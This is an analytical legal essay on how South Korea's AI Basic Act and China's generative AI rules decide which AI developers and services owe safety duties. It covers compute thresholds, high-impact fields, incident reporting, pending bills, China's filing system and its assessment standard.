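The test is also circular. Article 32 requires a developer to identify and assess risks only if its AI poses a risk of broad and serious harm, so the developer has to do at least some of the assessment to find out whether the duty applies. A company that tests its model and finds some ability to attack computer networks has gathered evidence that brings it under the law, while one that ran no such test can truthfully say it knows of no such risk. The ministry could close this gap by presuming the risk for any model above the compute threshold, as the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, and letting the developer rebut it. The wording that BSA quotes contains no such presumption.

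Developers first decide for themselves whether their AI meets the criteria, and Eichen dates the deadline for submitting results from that decision. A separate article of the Act lets a company ask the minister to confirm whether its AI is high-impact, but the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of article titles shows no equivalent for high-performance AI. A developer in doubt can ask the ministry's AI Basic Act Help Desk, which, according to the International Trade Administration, offers case-specific guidance. If the ministry later disagrees with the developer, it can use Article 40, which covers fact-finding investigations.

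### Modified models and the company that carries the duty

The duty usually falls on the developer that trained the AI. The Busan firm that buys access to the Toronto model and builds an essay marker on it is an AI-using business operator, so Article 32 doesn't apply to it. According to Eichen, a business that hires someone else to build its AI may still count as the developer if it has enough control over the design.

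A firm further down the chain takes on the duty if it modifies an AI substantially enough to bring it within the test. The draft notice does not define "substantial". The January guidelines give examples, which Eichen lists:

- changing at least a third of the parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", presumably a slip for "retraining");
- fine-tuning that alters what the system is for or how risky it is;
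- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with a high-impact AI;
- changing the deployment environment so that the system has wider uses.

BSA is worried about firms that fine-tune a model just below the compute line. Suppose the Toronto company had stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the Busan firm added 1.5 × 10^24. The total would be 1.005 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the line. If the model met the other conditions, the Busan firm would have to identify and reduce risks over the whole life cycle, including the original training, though it had no part in that stage and has never seen the data. The Toronto company, which did more than 98% of the computation, would have no duty under Article 32. BSA proposes that the firm modifying a model should be responsible only for the risks its modification creates.

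This is unfair, but it must be very rare. That fine-tuning run would be larger than the entire pretraining of Solar Open 2. With a more ordinary run of 10^20 FLOP, the firm would cross the threshold only if the base model were already within 0.0001% of it. BSA's remedy also has a drawback, because if the firm is responsible only for its own changes and the original developer is exempt, nobody has to assess the base model's risks.

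A modification seems much more likely to bring a model into scope through the harm condition. Suppose a Toronto developer trains a model with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP that can only answer questions in a chat window, and reasonably concludes that it poses no broad and serious risk. Another firm then connects the model to a browser, a code interpreter and the control software of several power stations. This adds no training compute, but it widens the system's uses in the way the guidelines describe, and the product could now do harm on a large scale. On this reading, the duty falls on the firm that made the connections. This result is more sensible than the one in BSA's example, because that firm knows more about the new danger than the Toronto developer does.

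The ministry has left open whether the duties attach to models or to systems, and whether the reading is right depends on the answer. 김 describes the object of the test as a system. BSA says the Act and the draft are both unclear and asks the ministry to choose models, because a condition about training compute describes a model. That argument fits the rest of the test poorly, because whether an AI is "operated" with the latest technology, and whether it could harm the public, depends partly on the product. If the ministry chose models, it would have one assessment per model instead of hundreds, but it would need another way to deal with the firm at the power stations.

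BSA expects a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 to consider this question, who should carry the duty, and whether a compute threshold is still appropriate. Practitioners outside BSA also find it unclear who owes which duties. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the lawyer 강지원 told a Seoul audience in November that this was still unclear.

### Foreign companies, unreleased models and the security exception

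The Toronto company can't escape by staying in Canada, since an effect on Korean users or markets is enough, as Cooley explains.

The company may also need a domestic representative, a person or firm with an address in Korea that acts for it before the ministry. If the company has no Korean address or office of its own, it must appoint one when it meets any of these criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, about $662 million at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate;
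- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, about $6.6 million;
- an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order.

Meeting one criterion is enough to require a representative, unlike in the test for the safety duties. The revenue threshold for AI services is also low. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration says that it counts only sales in Korea, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP will usually have passed it unless it has yet to sell anything. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the Article 32 measures. But the two rules are independent, so a foreign start-up with a very large model and no revenue could owe the safety duties without having to appoint a representative, and the ministry would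 then have to contact it abroad.

The texts are unclear on whether the test covers a model still in training. Compute accumulates during the run, so a model planned for 2 × 10^26 FLOP does not meet the compute condition until about halfway through. California avoids this problem by covering developers that intend to train a model past the compute threshold, but neither Eichen nor Shin & Kim describes a similar Korean rule. Once the duties apply, however, they cover the model's whole life cycle, including training. A developer that expects its model to meet the test would be wise to start keeping risk records on the first day of training, because it can't monitor a run after it has finished.

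A model that a company keeps for its own staff probably falls outside the safety duties, but this is not certain. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, and a company that keeps its model in-house has not provided it. However, most companies with such a model already sell others, which makes them AI developers, and the definition does not clearly limit their duties to the models they have released. The OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face break-in would have been a difficult case for the ministry. Two exceptions for internal use don't resolve the question, because neither concerns the safety duties of the company that trained the model. According to Eichen, one keeps a firm that only experiments with someone else's AI from counting as an AI-using operator. According to Shin & Kim, the other waives notices and labels for AI that a business uses purely internally.

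Cooley describes the exception for defence and security work as covering AI systems for national security purposes or those that a presidential decree designates. The exception presumably depends on what a system is used for and leaves civilian uses covered, since it would make little sense for a commercial model to lose its safety duties everywhere because an army had also bought a licence.

### What a covered developer has to do

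The guidelines turn Article 32's duties on risks, incidents and reporting to the minister into more concrete tasks, which Eichen sets out in detail.

The developer identifies risks through research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It looks for errors, bias, security weaknesses, opportunities for misuse and risks to society as a whole. People from several disciplines then assess how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. They must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and they update the assessment every quarter. The developer deals with risks in order of severity and likelihood, gets higher-level approval for the more serious ones, and then repeats the assessment to see whether its measures worked.

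It must decide in advance what counts as an incident, watch for early signs of one, and appoint a dedicated team that can call in outside experts. Everyone involved in the system's life cycle needs training in the procedures. The guidelines' examples of incidents include harmful or illegal outputs, leaks of personal data and loss of control over the system.

| What the developer sends to the ministry | Deadline | Text |
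|---|---|---|
| Documentation of its risk and incident measures | 3 months after determining that the AI meets the test | Guidelines |
| An update, if a modification raises the risk or a new risk appears | 1 month | Guidelines |
| Notice that an incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Guidelines, draft notice |
| Report on the initial response | 7 days after the notice of the incident | Guidelines, draft notice |
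| Report on the outcome | 15 days after the notice of the incident | Guidelines, draft notice |

If the Toronto company learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must report it to the ministry by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If it reports on Tuesday, its account of the initial response is due the following Tuesday, and its final report is due on Wednesday of the week after that. The final report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, what the company has done to remove any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

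BSA says the notice creates an additional obligation to report incidents. If that's right, then until the ministry adopts the notice, a developer that misses the 24-hour deadline has departed from a guideline but has probably not broken a binding rule. It would still breach the Act if it had no system for responding to incidents.

The draft defines an incident loosely, as any case in which a risk "is actually realized", or public safety is seriously harmed, "due to a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". Only the part about public safety requires the harm to be serious. A chatbot that discloses one customer's address has infringed a fundamental right, and read literally, the draft might require the company to report it within a day. BSA would limit reports to listed harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. It also argues that developers will list fewer risks if every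 risk on their lists becomes reportable once it materialises.

BSA's complaint about the deadlines is only partly convincing. The Korean 24-hour deadline is stricter than the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which allow 15 days in general, 10 after a death and 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure. But a first notice needs to include little more than the fact that something has happened. Finding the cause of a failure in a large model within the following 15 days is harder, and a rigid deadline may lead companies to name a cause just because the form has a field for one. BSA also asks when the 24 hours begin, since a company may suspect an incident well before it confirms one, and who has to report if the deployer knows about the incident and the developer doesn't. The draft doesn't specify either.

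### Fines, orders and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000 at the exchange rate Cooley uses. Cooley lists four grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, violating a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Breaching Article 32 isn't on the list, so a developer that never assesses its risks seems to face no fine unless the ministry orders it to do so and it refuses.

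The maximum fine is 30 million won. That is 0.3% of a year's AI revenue for a company earning 10 billion won from AI, just large enough to need a representative, and negligible for a leading developer. The ministry can also issue a corrective order suspending a service that threatens safety. This is a stronger sanction, because losing the Korean market would cost any large AI company far more than the fine.

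The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, which it may extend, so fines should not ordinarily begin before 22 January 2027. During the grace period, it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Shin & Kim say the grace period also covers corrective orders, while Eichen warns that the ministry keeps the authority to issue them. These can both be true, since the ministry may hold a power and promise not to use it. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), the lawyer 이근우 warns companies that their duties still apply even though the government has deferred the sanctions.

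### Which models meet the test

In September 2025, four months before the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10^26 compute standard and that the government expected some to do so soon. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4, both already released, had used between four and five times that much compute. The ministry may have wanted figures from the developers themselves, or may have meant the whole test, not just the compute standard.

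On the day the law took effect, Asia News Network wrote that its technical thresholds covered only a very limited set of advanced models. The ministry doesn't appear to have named any model as covered since then. Judging by the accounts of Eichen and Shin & Kim, the law does not require the ministry to publish a list, so a developer could have submitted its documents without the public knowing.

Grok 4 is no longer the newest frontier model, but it is the easiest to test because Epoch AI has estimated its compute. It would meet the compute condition even if that estimate were four times too high. Its technology was among the most advanced in July 2025, but xAI could argue that it no longer qualifies if the ministry reads "constructed and operated" in the way that allows older models to lose coverage. On harm, xAI would have to consider what the model can do with the tools its users give it.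 A general-purpose model of that size, offered to the public and able to write and run code, seems to me to pose the kind of risk the decree describes, but a training compute figure can't establish that, and xAI would make the first assessment. Grok 4 is therefore probably covered if Koreans can use it, though the technology condition gives xAI its best argument against coverage.

The newest closed models meet the technology condition more clearly, but Korean officials may have to ask the developers how much compute they used.

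Pretraining the Korean model A.X K2 took only a fifty-ninth of the 10^26 floating-point operations that the decree requires. Its developer would have to train the same design on about 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning and data preparation could not plausibly make up the difference. A.X K2 therefore fails the compute condition, and its developer does not need to assess the other two conditions, which concern how advanced the model is and what harm it might do.

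Solar Open 2 is even further below the threshold. Unless a Korean company has a far larger model whose figures it hasn't published, the heaviest safety duties in South Korea's law currently fall only on foreign developers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports a National Assembly bill that would let the state designate dangerous models directly. Until such a bill passes, a Korean developer is much more likely to fall under the Act's other test, which is based on what an AI is used for.

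## South Korea's second test, by use, and the bills to change both

The Act's other category, high-impact AI, has no compute threshold. It covers AI systems that are used in a listed field and could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. A company that builds Solar Open 2 into a tool for ranking job applicants may therefore still owe safety duties, even though the model took less than a hundredth of the training compute set as the threshold in Article 32.

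### The ten fields

Article 2 of the Act, in CSET's translation, lists these fields:

- energy supply;
- the production of drinking water;
- the provision of health care;
- medical devices, including digital ones;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, in criminal investigations and arrests;
- judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments";
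- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school.

The government can add fields by presidential decree but doesn't seem to have done so. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists the same ten fields.

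Most of the fields are easy to recognise. For example, a company knows whether its software runs a water plant. The field that includes hiring and loans is harder to recognise because the Act defines it by its effect on a person and gives two examples. Most current disputes are about what else belongs in that field.

The Busan firm's essay marker assesses secondary-school pupils, so it is in a listed field whatever the size of the model underneath.

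### How serious and how likely the harm is

A system in a listed field is high-impact only if it also meets the criteria in a second step. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes this step in the ministry's draft guideline. The assessor looks at the system's purpose, functions and context, then asks how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. Numerical indicators are welcome but not decisive, and the assessor may also consider the system's benefits and whether society accepts it. According to Chambers' summary, the draft decree added the frequency of the risk and the particular features of the field.

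Suppose the essay marker marks 100,000 essays a year and gets one in 200 badly wrong, or 500 in total. Most of those mistakes would do little harm if the essays were weekly practice that a teacher hands back with comments, but some could lose pupils a university place if the marks counted towards admission. The firm might answer that tired human markers also get one essay in 200 wrong, so its software has not heightened the risk. The draft guideline's wording allows that argument, though an official could reply that a model may make the same mistake about every pupil who writes in a certain way, whereas a human marker's mistakes are scattered.

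So the firm can't tell from the software alone whether its AI counts as high-impact. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a lawyer's guide, advises companies to record how often harm may occur and how people use the output in real decisions.

### Asking the ministry for a ruling

A company must decide before deployment whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the minister to confirm if it is unsure, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A company that concludes on its own that its system is high-impact can start carrying out the duties without asking.

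The US technology trade group CCIA described the timetable in its comments on the September 2025 draft decree. The ministry would have 30 days to answer, or 60 if the product was complex. A company that disagreed would have 10 days to ask the ministry to reconsider, and the ministry would then have 30 days to consult an expert committee and reply. The full process could take 100 days.

CCIA wanted a faster route, taking perhaps 15 days, for systems that are clearly not high-impact. It also proposed that a company should not be liable if it launches while waiting for the ministry's decision, having reasonably judged that its system is not high-impact, and the ministry later disagrees. The case for the second request is stronger, because without it a company has a reason not to ask the ministry at all. But it could also let an AI that the ministry later finds to be high-impact score loan applicants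 for three months without any of the safeguards.

### What a high-impact operator must do

Article 34 requires five measures, and the decree adds rules on what the operator must publish at its premises or on its website.

| Measure | What it involves | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | A policy and an organisation for finding and treating risks over the system's life | The main points |
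| Explanation | The result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible | The main points |
| User protection | A plan to protect users, including a way to contest a decision | The plan |
| Human oversight | A person who supervises the system and can step in | That person's name and contact details |
| Records | Documents that show the measures and the evidence for them, kept for five years | Nothing |

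The operator may leave trade secrets out of what it publishes. It also has a transparency duty to tell users in advance that the product runs on high-impact AI, and it must "make efforts" to assess the effect on people's basic rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have had this assessment, according to the ministry's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), so the softer duty to assess may matter a good deal to a firm that sells to schools or city halls.

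In practice the measures need not be burdensome. The duties guideline, which is not binding, says that human oversight doesn't require watching the system around the clock, and that a small firm can give the job to existing staff. It recommends that whoever manages the risks be independent of the development team. It also says that while a firm that trained its own model can look for faults in the network and retrain it, a firm that builds on a downloaded open-weight model should concentrate on testing inputs and outputs, check the weaknesses that others have already reported, and add filters.

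The duties fall on different companies than under Article 32. Under the guideline, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as that system's developer, so the Busan firm carries the developer's duties for the essay marker. If a second firm buys the finished product and offers it to schools without significant changes, the decree treats that firm as having done whatever the Busan firm did on risk, explanation and user protection.

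This sensibly gives the work to the company that chose the use, but that company may lack the information it needs. Only the Toronto company can describe the data it trained on. A deployer may ask a developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to try to cooperate.

As under Article 32, a company that fails to manage risks can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the failure, but a company that fails to tell users about the AI can be fined without such an order, according to DLA Piper.

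### The bank that provides loans, not AI

At a Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026, 김 reports, the lawyer 강지원 (Kang Ji-won) gave the example of a bank that might owe none of these duties. The bank builds its own AI and uses it to score loan applicants. Its customers receive loans, but the AI never leaves the bank.

The argument depends on the word "provides", as it does for models that a company keeps in-house under Article 32. The Act's duties bind only "AI business operators", meaning deployers and developers, who count as such only if they provide the AI they develop. In the translation that CCIA reproduces, a deployer provides AI products or services by using AI that a developer has provided. The bank has developed AI, but it can argue that it isn't a developer under the Act because it doesn't provide that AI. It can also argue that it isn't a deployer, both because a loan is not an AI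 product and because no developer provided the AI.

If that is right, the bank doesn't have to prepare a risk plan, provide an explanation, or tell applicants that an AI scored them. Kang thinks the lack of notice is especially harmful, because people who don't know about the AI can't challenge its result or ask for redress.

An official could reply that Article 34 applies to an operator that provides high-impact AI "or a product or service using it", and that a loan approved by software is plausibly a service using AI. The duties guideline also defines an AI service broadly enough to include services that use an AI product. But both replies help only if the bank is an operator. Even if a loan can be an AI service, a deployer must use someone else's AI, and this bank made its own. The official would have to argue that the bank "provides" its AI to applicants by running their details through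 it.

The Act's purpose supports the official's reading. The legislature named loan assessment as an example, and lenders assess loans. It also listed decisions by public bodies, which grant licences and benefits but rarely supply AI. On the bank's reading, the Act would cover almost no one in these fields except outside suppliers.

Under the bank's reading, identical scoring systems would also carry different duties depending on who built them. If a second bank bought the same system from a software firm, that firm would owe the duties in Article 34 because it develops and provides AI. An applicant whom both banks rejected on the same score would have the protection of those duties only at the second bank. A bank that wanted to avoid the duties would therefore have a reason to build its system in-house.

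Kang said only that the text allows a company to argue that in-house AI is exempt, and asked for a clearer definition. The decree's exception for purely internal use gives the bank another argument against notifying applicants, although the score decides whether someone outside the bank gets a mortgage, even if the applicant never sees it. The Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, introduced updated AI guidelines for the sector in June 2026, but guidelines can't make a bank an operator under a different statute. The ministry could publish its own reading of "provides", but the definition is in the Act, so a firm answer would need an amendment or a court judgment.

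The same reasoning works for any employer that writes its own software for sorting job applications.

### Insurance, investing and the human signature

Even a company that accepts it is an operator may not know whether its product is in a listed field. Kang asked whether insurance pricing and automated investing belong with loan assessment. Insurance pricing fits the wording better. An insurer that sets a premium evaluates a particular person, and the result determines what that person must pay. That is close to a loan assessment, so the argument would mostly move to the second step, where a premium 2% too high is less serious than one that leaves a sick person uninsured. A program that trades shares can lose someone's savings, but it evaluates the shares rather than the person. It would come closer to the wording if it first judged how much risk the customer could bear. Kang asked the government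 only to say which of these services are in the category, not to include them all.

The scope of "employment" is similarly unclear. CSET's translation uses that word, but the Korean term, 채용, means hiring, which leaves out promotion and the allocation of work. 안 reports that a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would add AI that significantly affects decisions on placing, assigning or managing workers.

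Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the category excludes cases in which a human intervenes in the final decision, because these are considered controllable. According to Kang, though, if an employee consults an AI score before deciding on an applicant, someone has to find out how much the score influenced the outcome.

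Kang's approach is harder to apply than a rule based only on a human signature, but much harder to abuse. A loan officer who signs 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If the officer departs from the AI's recommendation once a week, the signature is very weak evidence of who is deciding. A signature rule would also undercut Article 34, which gives high-impact operators five duties, including human oversight. A company could escape all five by adding nominal oversight. A regulator could measure the AI's influence by asking how often staff overrule it, but only if the company had kept those figures.

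Kang said some companies were already considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact under the Act.

### Why a general-purpose agent is usually outside

An AI agent that writes code or operates a browser can do serious damage, but programming and browsing are not on the list, so the agent fails the first step and the second is never applied. If the model behind the agent was trained with only 10^25 FLOP, it also falls outside the high-performance test.

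A coding agent's legal position changes when someone puts it to a listed use. If a firm adapts one to control part of the electricity grid, it has made an energy system, and under the guideline that firm becomes the developer. CCIA worried that general-purpose AI might fall into the category merely because somebody could put it to a listed use, and asked the ministry to count only AI provided "with the intent" of such a use. That would protect developers from customers they know nothing about, but it would also let a developer avoid the category by ruling out hiring uses in its terms of service while selling to recruiters.

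Suppose a manager at an ordinary company tells a browsing agent to read 500 online profiles and pick 20 people to interview. The agent is being used for hiring, but its developer never offered a hiring tool, and the manager's company can argue, like the bank, that it provides jobs, so the duties may fall on nobody.

### Two bills that would add a trigger

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 describes two that would cover models or agents that meet neither existing test.

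Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced one of the bills on 3 August with nine other members. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that the state believes could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks separate safety management or a response to cyber threats for high-risk models. Their argument leaves out Article 32, which requires incident monitoring for the few models it covers.

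The bill's duties would apply to any model the state designates, whatever its training compute or field of use. An official could therefore designate GLM-5.3, but developers could not be sure in advance whether their own models would be designated.

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party had introduced the other bill on 25 June, with eleven colleagues. It would require operators to set the scope of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would apply to any product that is an agent, a test that is easy for a company to recognise and that covers the coding and browsing agents the list of fields leaves out. The test also covers an assistant that books meeting rooms, unless lawmakers add a threshold or let the duty vary with what the agent can access. Because the duty falls on operators, the bill would not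 change the position of Kang's bank, which could again say that it provides only loans if its in-house scorer became an agent.

On 7 August, none of the nine bills was law. Seven were before the Assembly's science and ICT committee, and the other two were open for public comment. 안 does not say which two.

### Amend first, and assess before adding

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, approved a framework for AI legislation. The committee's reason, reported by 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, was that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in all four years of the previous Assembly, or more than four and a half times as many per month.

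Ministries should now try amending the AI Basic Act, another existing law, or the rules beneath them before they propose a new statute. The exception is defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover and where the committee wants ministries to consider a separate law first. The committee also allowed for separate laws where industry needs one quickly, as with AI data centres. For businesses, the aim is to clarify existing standards rather than add new duties. But if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law can't handle, the government intends to legislate fast.

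Kang's request for a clearer definition fits this framework easily. The two bills are harder to place because they amend the existing Act, as the committee prefers, but also add duties. Kim Sung-won's bill is harder still because it concerns national security. The planned security law is meant for AI that the armed forces and security agencies use, whereas the bill covers any model that might threaten the country, including a commercial one. Lawmakers could put the power to designate in either statute, since the framework guides ministries and does not bind the Assembly.

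Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, spoke at the same seminar as Kang and was wary of adding rules merely because someone expects a problem. Jeong wants lawmakers to assess first which rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and society. Kim reports that Jeong still favors some requirements for agents. Because an agent can take many steps in a short time, Jeong wants operators to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. Jeong also wants the law to divide responsibility between the developer and the company that runs the service, including when a model was sound when supplied but went wrong after a later update, and thinks the Act says too little about compensation for victims.

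Jeong pointed to a trade-off in human approval that Kim Hyun's bill would have to settle. If a person checks an agent's work only at the end, the damage may already be done, but requiring approval for every step leaves little reason to use an agent. Jeong would separate the actions that need prior approval from those the agent may take alone. An assessment could test where to draw that line. For example, companies could try several permission rules and count the errors stopped and the hours lost under each. The drawback is that an assessment would cause delay when agents are already in use.

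## China's test of public reach and influence on opinion

In China, whether a company owes safety duties depends mainly on who can use its service, while in South Korea it depends on how the model was trained or what the software does. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August and contain no compute threshold.

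A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China (Article 2) has general duties, such as keeping illegal content out of the output and handling complaints. If the service also has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" (Article 17), the company must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm or service with the regulator, which is called filing.

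### Who counts as the public

Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for people in mainland China. It explicitly excludes the development and use of generative AI that does not serve the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

The regulator added that exemption late. The April 2023 draft, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), covered the "research, development, and use" of products with generative functions, so it could have applied to a laboratory that had no users yet. It also required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. Three months later, the final text left out research and required the assessment only for services that could influence opinion.

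The Measures don't define "the public". They don't apply to a hospital in Wuhan whose doctors use a language model to draft their notes, but they do apply if the hospital puts the model into an app for patients. It is less clear whether they cover a trial with 500 invited users or a service sold only to businesses.

Article 22 counts anyone who offers generative services through "a programmable interface or other means" as a provider, so selling access through an interface doesn't exempt a developer from the rules. If the Toronto company sells such access to a Chinese bank whose staff use it to summarise contracts, the exemption should hold because nobody outside the bank uses the service. If the buyer instead makes a language-learning app for consumers, the app maker is clearly a provider, and the Toronto company arguably is too.

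The test of public reach applies wherever the company is based. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against a service from abroad that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. Foreign phone makers do file. 孙 (2026), in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”*, a Science and Technology Daily report on Beijing, lists Samsung's phone assistant among those filed there. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reported in July that Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-phone models to complete filing.

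### Where the phrase about public opinion comes from

In 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on security assessments for internet services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and livestreaming, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take specific action.

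Regulators then reused the phrase in rules for newer technology. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, describes two sets of these rules. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm (software that selects or ranks what a user sees) has these attributes has had to file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment. Since January 2023, the filing duty has also covered companies that run "deep synthesis" services, which use algorithms to generate or alter text, voices, images and video, and companies that supply the technology for them. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies the same test to generative AI.

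The phrase suits a forum better than a chatbot. Forum users can address thousands of strangers and organise gatherings, whereas a chatbot normally answers one person at a time. A company could therefore argue that its assistant gives nobody a channel for public opinion. An official could reply that a service answering the same question for ten million people can influence what they think, and that users post its answers elsewhere. The wording favours the official because "capabilities" refers to what a service could do, so nobody has to show that it has influenced anyone, and "or" means that one attribute is enough.

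In practice, officials seem to read the phrase broadly. 孙 reports that Beijing's filed and registered products include models for particular industries and models that run on phones, as well as general chatbots. This suggests that a company offering a consumer product with an open text box should expect to file it. A company has a better case for not filing a tool that only reports when a parcel will arrive. The filings don't prove where the legal boundary lies, because a cautious company may file a service that a court would not have required it to file.

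### Three procedures and a lighter one

A covered provider first carries out the security assessment, itself or through an outside assessor. It then files its algorithm, which under the 2022 rules means giving the regulator the algorithm's type, field of use and a self-assessment report within ten working days of starting the service.

The third procedure, usually called model filing, takes the most work. Article 17 mentions only the assessment and the algorithm filing, and regulators developed model filing afterwards to apply the Measures. The provider submits its assessment and supporting material to its provincial internet office, which passes the application to the CAC. The provider completes this process before launching to the public.

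A company whose app or function directly calls someone else's filed model, through an interface or by other means, has an easier route. It registers with the local internet office instead of filing. Once the app is online, it must show users the name of the model and its filing or registration number. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's notice of 20 November, contains these rules and the latest official count. The table combines that count with the end-of-2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

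| Period | Filed nationally | Registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Added January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations overtook filings in 2026, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October. More companies are building products on models that the regulator has already seen. These figures count services and apps, so they don't show how many separate models China has, but they give an idea of the workload that comes with a test based on public reach. By comparison, Epoch AI had counted 33 models over the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025.

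The lighter route also puts pressure on foreign developers. Local registration is only for apps built on a filed model, so a Chinese app maker that calls the Toronto company's unfiled model doesn't qualify, and will usually find it simpler to switch to a Chinese model.

A provider that breaks the Interim Measures faces penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For most companies, the main threat is removal. In a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI apps, Beijing took down 57 applications and 2,337 accounts, though 孙 does not report how many of the apps had failed to file.

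### What the assessment looks for

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and is translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are. But the standard's stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, so a provider that ignores it is asking officials to approve a service that doesn't meet their own criteria. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

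The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
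| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about political and social content or discrimination. The provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

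To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand, then check at least 1,000 with software. The standard requires at least 90% of the model's unfiltered answers to be free of all 31 risks.

A separate test measures refusals. Assessors ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also ask 300 it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 15. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics.

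A provider may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering the data, the provider must check at least 4,000 items by hand and a tenth of the data with software. At least 96% of the items checked by hand must be clean, and at least 98% of those checked by software. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

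Because the 90% rate pools all the risks, a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a type with 20 questions makes up 1% of a random sample. A model could fail every question about privacy, trade secrets and seven other types of that size, and still score 91%. The refusal test also checks the 17 types in the first two groups, but it need not cover the other 14.

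### Content and capability

All 31 types in the standard describe bad content or, in a few commercial cases, bad conduct by the company. Twenty-nine are what the standard calls illegal and unhealthy information, and the other two concern accuracy and usefulness. None mentions hacking, weapons or loss of human control. The drafters knew of these dangers, because they based the standard on a February 2024 technical document that advised providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

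Some of the broader types could still cover a dangerous answer. Working code for an attack on a power station presumably falls under endangering national security or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, and a careful provider could write questions about it. But a provider could also meet every minimum in the standard without including any questions about computer intrusion.

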